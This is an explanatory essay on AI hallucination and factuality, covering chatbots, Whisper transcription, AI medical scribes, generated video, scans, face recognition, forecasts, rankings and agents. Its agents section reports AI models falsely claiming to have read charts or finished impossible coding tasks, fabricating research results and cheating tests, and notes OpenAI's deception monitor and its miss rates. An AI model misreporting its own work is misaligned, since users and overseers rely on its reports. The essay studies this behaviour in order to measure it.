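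Liability can also make developers withhold useful answers. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a user and a wrong one does $4 of harm. Answering then benefits users on average if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. But suppose the developer earns only 5 cents per answer and must pay for all the harm. It loses money unless

0.05 > 4 × (1 − p)

so it answers only if p, the probability of being right, is above 98.75%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right would be worth 75 cents to the user on average, and the developer would withhold it. Without any liability, the developer earns its 5 cents for every guess and has no direct reason to withhold even the worst ones. A rule that penalises only carelessness avoids much of this problem, because a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining errors.

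In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking a name stops the falsehoods, but it also withholds true information about that person and everyone else with the same name.

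### Regulating more than accuracy

Li and colleagues think regulators already focus too much on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate can cause or conceal other harms. People may trust a more accurate model too much and stop checking its answers. A model can also give flattering answers, suggest a consensus that doesn't exist or oversimplify a dispute, and still score well on a test of facts.

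The evidence for the first part is limited. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a good record earned extra trust, but not enough to cancel the benefit of fewer errors. The second part has stronger support. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, a chatbot confirmed people's wrong guesses, and a regulator that checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong with it.

Alongside efforts to make models more accurate, Li and colleagues want regulators to add other safeguards, such as clear signals of uncertainty, more transparency and more control for users. Signals of uncertainty are the easiest of these to test, because a regulator can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Flattery and false consensus are harder to regulate, and Li and colleagues add to the difficulty by defining hallucination broadly enough to include an overly deferential tone. A court would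 struggle to decide whether a chatbot had been too deferential, but it can establish a fact such as whether Minnesota's attorney general sued a solar company.

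## Whether the concept applies to other kinds of AI

A court can test whether an accusation in an AI Overview is true because the accusation is made in words. Many AI systems instead produce pictures, scores or rankings. Whether these outputs can be false depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does the output represent the world as being some way?
2. Does anyone present it as a record or report?
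3. Does someone act on it as one?

Suppose a drawing of a museum's ground floor shows a door in the north wall that the real building doesn't have. If the drawing illustrates a novel about a burglary, nobody is claiming that the door exists. If the museum prints it in a leaflet for visitors, the museum is making a false claim. If a firefighter relies on the drawing from the novel, the mistake is just as dangerous as it would be in the leaflet, but the firefighter turned the drawing into a claim.

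Factuality fully applies when an output represents the world and someone presents it as a record. If nobody presents it as a record but someone relies on it as one, the claim comes from the person relying on it.

### Words that nobody spoke

People quote and file transcripts as records of what was said, so a transcript should be faithful to the recording. If a speaker gives the wrong closing day for a museum, a good transcript repeats the mistake.

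Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, can write text when nobody is speaking. One part of it turns the sound into numbers. The other part is a language model, which predicts the transcript one token at a time:

p(next token | sound, tokens so far)

When someone clearly says "Tuesday", the sound largely determines what a speech recognition model predicts. Silence provides little evidence, so the prediction depends mostly on which texts were common in training. To write nothing, the model has to choose the token that ends the transcript. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 0.3 and "Thank" 0.4. It writes "Thank", and then "you for watching" is a likely continuation. Zolkepli (2026) explains the fault this way in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* and has collected 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages.

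The best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In April and May 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they contained violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a link to a website. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added text about a knife and the killing of several people.

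Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. Pauses probably explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. When Koenecke and colleagues analyzed aphasia, pauses and other factors together, longer pauses predicted invented text, but aphasia no longer had a statistically significant effect of its own. The true rates were probably higher for both groups, because the researchers looked for text that changed between two runs and so missed any invention that came out the same both times.

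Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led it to produce made-up text still did. Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced nothing comparable on those 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favoured the other companies, because the researchers had chosen the recordings on which Whisper failed.

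Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, tested three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR. They wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large-v3 version. Zolkepli compared it with a version that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had trained further, partly on sounds without speech.

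| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote words over silence | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other sounds without speech | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that someone really spoke | 69.8% | 41.1% |

Mesolitica's version invents much less but also misses more real speech, much as a chatbot can learn to abstain too often. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both silent clips and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the stock phrases. The best version produced words for only one of the 42 silent test clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, the silence test was small, and the new version still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

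The rate can be 62% on silence and only 1.4% on interviews because most interview recordings are largely speech. Zolkepli searched existing collections for obvious failures and found them in 54.7% of noisy YouTube clips, 2.9% of clips from meetings and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates. A transcript of a debate is therefore much more reliable than a transcript of a near-silent recording.

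The usual measure of a recogniser's quality hardly registers such inventions. It is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I)/N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words actually spoken. In a recording of 10,000 words, an invented ten-word accusation raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points, the same as ten trivial slips. For a silent clip N is zero, so the rate is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts any text at all as a hallucination when there is no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used this kind of test to evaluate a method that adjusts Whisper's internal activity. It cut the rate for large-v3 from 87% to 27%,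 with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Machine translation should meet the same standard as transcription. A translation of an outdated museum sign should keep the wrong closing day, because a visitor who reads a silently corrected version is misinformed about the sign. Translation systems also use a language model to predict the output, so they can produce fluent text unrelated to the source, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell.

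### Medical notes

AI scribes use speech recognition and a language model to turn a medical consultation into a note. The clinician signs the note, and other clinicians rely on it when they treat the patient, so the answer to all three questions is yes.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, none with real patients. An AI model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. An independent clinician who reviewed 12 of the confirmed errors agreed with all of them.

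Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. This kind of error can occur even when every word comes from the patient. If a patient reports a "red rash on the left arm" and the scribe puts those words under "Physical examination" instead of "History", the note falsely implies that the clinician saw the rash.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced one reviewing model's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample had an error. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by the maker of one AI scribe, in which 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' own notes for the same consultations contained hallucinations. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes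 compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes, particularly in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. Ontario, Canada, played two simulated consultations to each company that wanted to supply AI scribes to its health services. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), accuracy made up only 4% of the possible score, and a company could get zero for it and still win approval. Nine of the 20 scribes that the province approved had fabricated content, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen had left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. A score for factuality would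 miss these omissions, which can harm the patient as much as false statements can.

### Pictures and scans

OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a clip of a steam train crossing the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. The clip has two tracks, while the real viaduct has one. The engine has an extra chimney, and a carriage bends as it goes round the curve.

The clip makes no claim about any real place if its caption is "A steam train crosses a viaduct", and a film-maker could use it for an imaginary railway. If the caption is "The Glenfinnan Viaduct", the second track becomes a false claim about the real viaduct, which has only one. Even without a caption, a travel website that puts the clip among its photographs presents it as footage, and a viewer who recognises the arches may assume it is footage wherever it appears.

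Adding the label "AI-generated" corrects only part of the false impression. Viewers learn from it that no camera recorded the scene, but they may still conclude that the viaduct has two tracks. A company that wants to avoid misleading people has to consider both whether viewers will think the scene was filmed and whether the place really looks like that.

A picture's factuality is also hard to score. The formula requires a count of claims, but a picture doesn't contain a definite number of them. A checker could list only the tracks and chimneys, or also the shape of every stone, so a score of 90% would depend heavily on that list.

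A medical scan can be a claim even without a caption, because the hospital presents it as a record of the patient's body and a radiologist may treat any spot on it as evidence. Some scanners save time by taking fewer measurements and using AI to reconstruct the full image. Suppose a scanner measures only the combined brightness of two neighbouring points, which is 10. The points could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. Software that has learned mostly from healthy tissue may choose 5 and 5, even if the true values are 9 and 1 because of a small tumour.

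In a real scanner, the measurements y come from the image x through

y = Ax

where A describes how the scanner works. If the scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has points, there is always some change z for which Az = 0, so x and x + z give exactly the same measurements. If z is a tumour, the software can add or remove it without contradicting the data. The image would then be faithful to the measurements but false about the patient. Detail of this kind is what Baker and Kanade approvingly called hallucination when their software sharpened blurred pictures. In a holiday photograph it is an improvement, while in a scan it could lead to an unnecessary operation.

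### From a similar face to the same person

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how close two lists are. A score of 0.83 can be a correct measure of how similar two photographs are by the software's method. It becomes a claim about identity when someone takes it to mean that the photographs show the same person.

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had run a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. They marked the result as a lead that didn't justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody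 before prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000, and its police agreed not to make arrests based solely on face recognition.

The line-up added little evidence, although it seemed to confirm the match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew only the video was likely to pick him for the same reason.

Large databases make false matches likely even with very accurate face recognition software. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search for a thief among ten million photographs produces about ten false matches. About ten of the eleven matches are wrong even if the software also finds the thief, and all of them are wrong if the thief isn't in the database. Unless its developers set a minimum score for reporting a match, software that returns the closest faces will do so even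 when the thief isn't there, much as Whisper can produce text from silent audio.

Sometimes the system turns the score into a decision. Ontario uses face recognition to check the identity of people who register for online government services. The province's Auditor General found that the supplier had tested the software on a sample that was too small and didn't represent Ontario's population. The auditor didn't measure how often the system wrongly rejects people, but warned that some groups may face more rejections or delays. A wrongful rejection would be a false claim that two photographs of the same person show different people.

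### Forecasts

A hurricane forecast describes the future, so people have to act on it before anyone can check it. It usually includes probabilities, which the formula for factuality can't score. If forecasters give a storm a 70% chance of reaching a city and the storm turns away, the forecast may still have been good.

Forecasters therefore measure accuracy and calibration. For a storm's path, accuracy is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance actually happen. The Brier score rewards both calibration and forecasts that distinguish likely events from unlikely ones:

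B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the storm reaches the city and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Factuality is a special case of this measure. If a chatbot states every claim with complete certainty, p is always 1. Each true claim then scores 0 and each false one scores 1, so B is the share of false claims and factuality is 1 − B. Measuring a system that expresses doubt requires the more general score.

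A forecasting model can be accurate and still badly calibrated, so calibration needs a separate test. Suppose one model's predicted storm positions are off by 210 kilometres on average and another's by 300. The first is more accurate, but it is overconfident if storms hit only half of the cities it gives a 70% chance of being hit.

Unlike a forecast that a bank will fail, a hurricane forecast can't cause the event it predicts. But it can reduce deaths by persuading people to evacuate, so a forecast of casualties is harder to judge than a forecast of the storm's path.

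### Rankings

The recommender systems behind social media feeds typically estimate how likely a user is to watch, click on or share each post, then show the posts with the highest estimates first. The resulting order isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be true or false. A company would add a claim if it labelled the list "The most reliable sources", and some users may assume that the top posts are more reliable even without such a label.

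Yet a recommender can change how many falsehoods people read without producing any. Suppose 2% of posts are false. If every post gets the same number of views, 2% of views go to falsehoods. If the system gives each false post three times as many views as a true one, the share rises to 5.8%, and if it gives each a third as many, it falls to 0.7%. A recommender should therefore be measured by the false share of what people see, which checking the system's own output would not reveal. The Munich court made a similar distinction between the statements in Google's AI Overviews and a list of links.

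### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, for example by opening files or running code, and then reports what it did. Its report is a claim about its own actions, and users rely on it so that they don't have to repeat the work.

A test described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) shows how such reports can go wrong. The company removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. If a question asks for the highest value of a blue line and the model answers "40", that might happen to be the right value for the missing chart, but the answer also falsely implies that the model had a chart to read.

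The system card for GPT-5, a safety document in which OpenAI gives the same result in rounded form, includes several related tests.

| Test | o3 failed | GPT-5 failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that the model should decline | 56% | 47% |

GPT-5 improved much more on the first three tests than on the last. OpenAI had trained it on coding tasks it couldn't complete, tools that didn't work and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting the problem. The last test, AbstentionBench, comes from other researchers and covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The drop from 87% to 9% therefore probably overstates how much better GPT-5 became at recognising what it can't do.

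All these tests set the model up to fail, so they don't show how often false reports occur in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran an automatic monitor on the models' written reasoning in a sample representing real conversations. It flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of conversations, 19% of the monitor's flags were wrong and it missed 16% of the real cases.

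False reports have continued in newer models. OpenAI still ran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes made-up research results among its examples of misbehaviour, and that OpenAI advises users to supervise the model on long coding tasks. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, says GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task 29% of the time in an outside test. Anthropic's Claude wrote that essay, so the figure needs checking against the original test. It also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 17%, which comes from different tasks.

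An agent's false report about its own actions can be easier to catch than a false claim about something outside the system, such as a museum. If an agent reports that it read a contract, the system's log should show whether it opened the file. A developer could have software compare the report with the log and block the report if they don't match. The log can't show whether the agent summarized the contract correctly, so somebody still has to check the summary.

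### One concept or several

The best argument for one wide concept is that very different systems fail in the same way. A speech recogniser given audio without speech, a scanner with too few measurements and an agent without a chart all lack evidence, and each can produce the kind of output that was common in its training. Developers in one field can therefore learn from those in another. For example, they can give almost any system an empty input and count how often it returns something other than "nothing found". A wide concept also suits products that combine several systems. If an AI scribe records the wrong drug, the patient is at risk whether the speech recogniser got the name wrong or the language model changed it.

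The argument for using separate concepts is that the right output depends on the system. A chatbot should correct a speaker's mistake about a museum, while a transcriber should preserve it. A forecaster whose 70% predictions turn out wrong three times in ten is well calibrated. The error rates also measure different things. Whisper fails on 62% of silent clips, and three AI scribes made errors in 31% of notes, but an average of the two figures would describe neither product.

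The terminology is unsettled. OpenAI's system card lists answers about missing images under "deception", which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, but the same passage describes earlier models as having "hallucinated" such answers. Both words fit. If a model says "The blue line reaches 40" about a missing chart, it makes an unsupported claim about the chart and falsely implies that it read it. Developers should record the two claims separately because they can use a log to detect the false claim about reading the chart, but need the chart itself to check the value.

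It makes sense to apply the term "factuality" broadly and "hallucination" more narrowly. Any output that somebody presents as a record can be accurate or inaccurate, so factuality also applies to transcripts and scans. "Hallucination" suits content that a system produces without evidence, but not a bad ranking, a missed diagnosis or a forecast that failed to predict a storm's turn. Whichever term applies, each kind of system needs its own measure.

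| Output | Does it represent the world? | Does anyone present it as a record? | Does anyone act on it as one? | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Yes, what people said | Yes | Yes | Faithfulness to the recording, including silence |
| Translation | Yes, what the source means | Yes | Yes | Faithfulness to the source |
| Medical note | Yes | Yes, once a clinician signs it | Yes | False claims and omissions |
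| Generated video without a label | Only an imaginary scene | No | Only if viewers mistake it for footage | None for factuality |
| The same video labelled as a real place | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Match with the place, and whether anyone filmed it |
| Medical scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Match with the patient's body |
| Face recognition score | Only how similar two photographs are | Sometimes, as an identification | Yes, if police make an arrest | False matches and missed matches |
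| Hurricane forecast | Yes, at a later date | No, as a prediction | Yes, as a prediction | Accuracy and calibration |
| Recommender's ranking | No | No, unless a label adds a claim | Sometimes | False share of what people see |
| Agent's report on its work | Yes, its own actions | Yes | Yes | Match with the log and the finished work |
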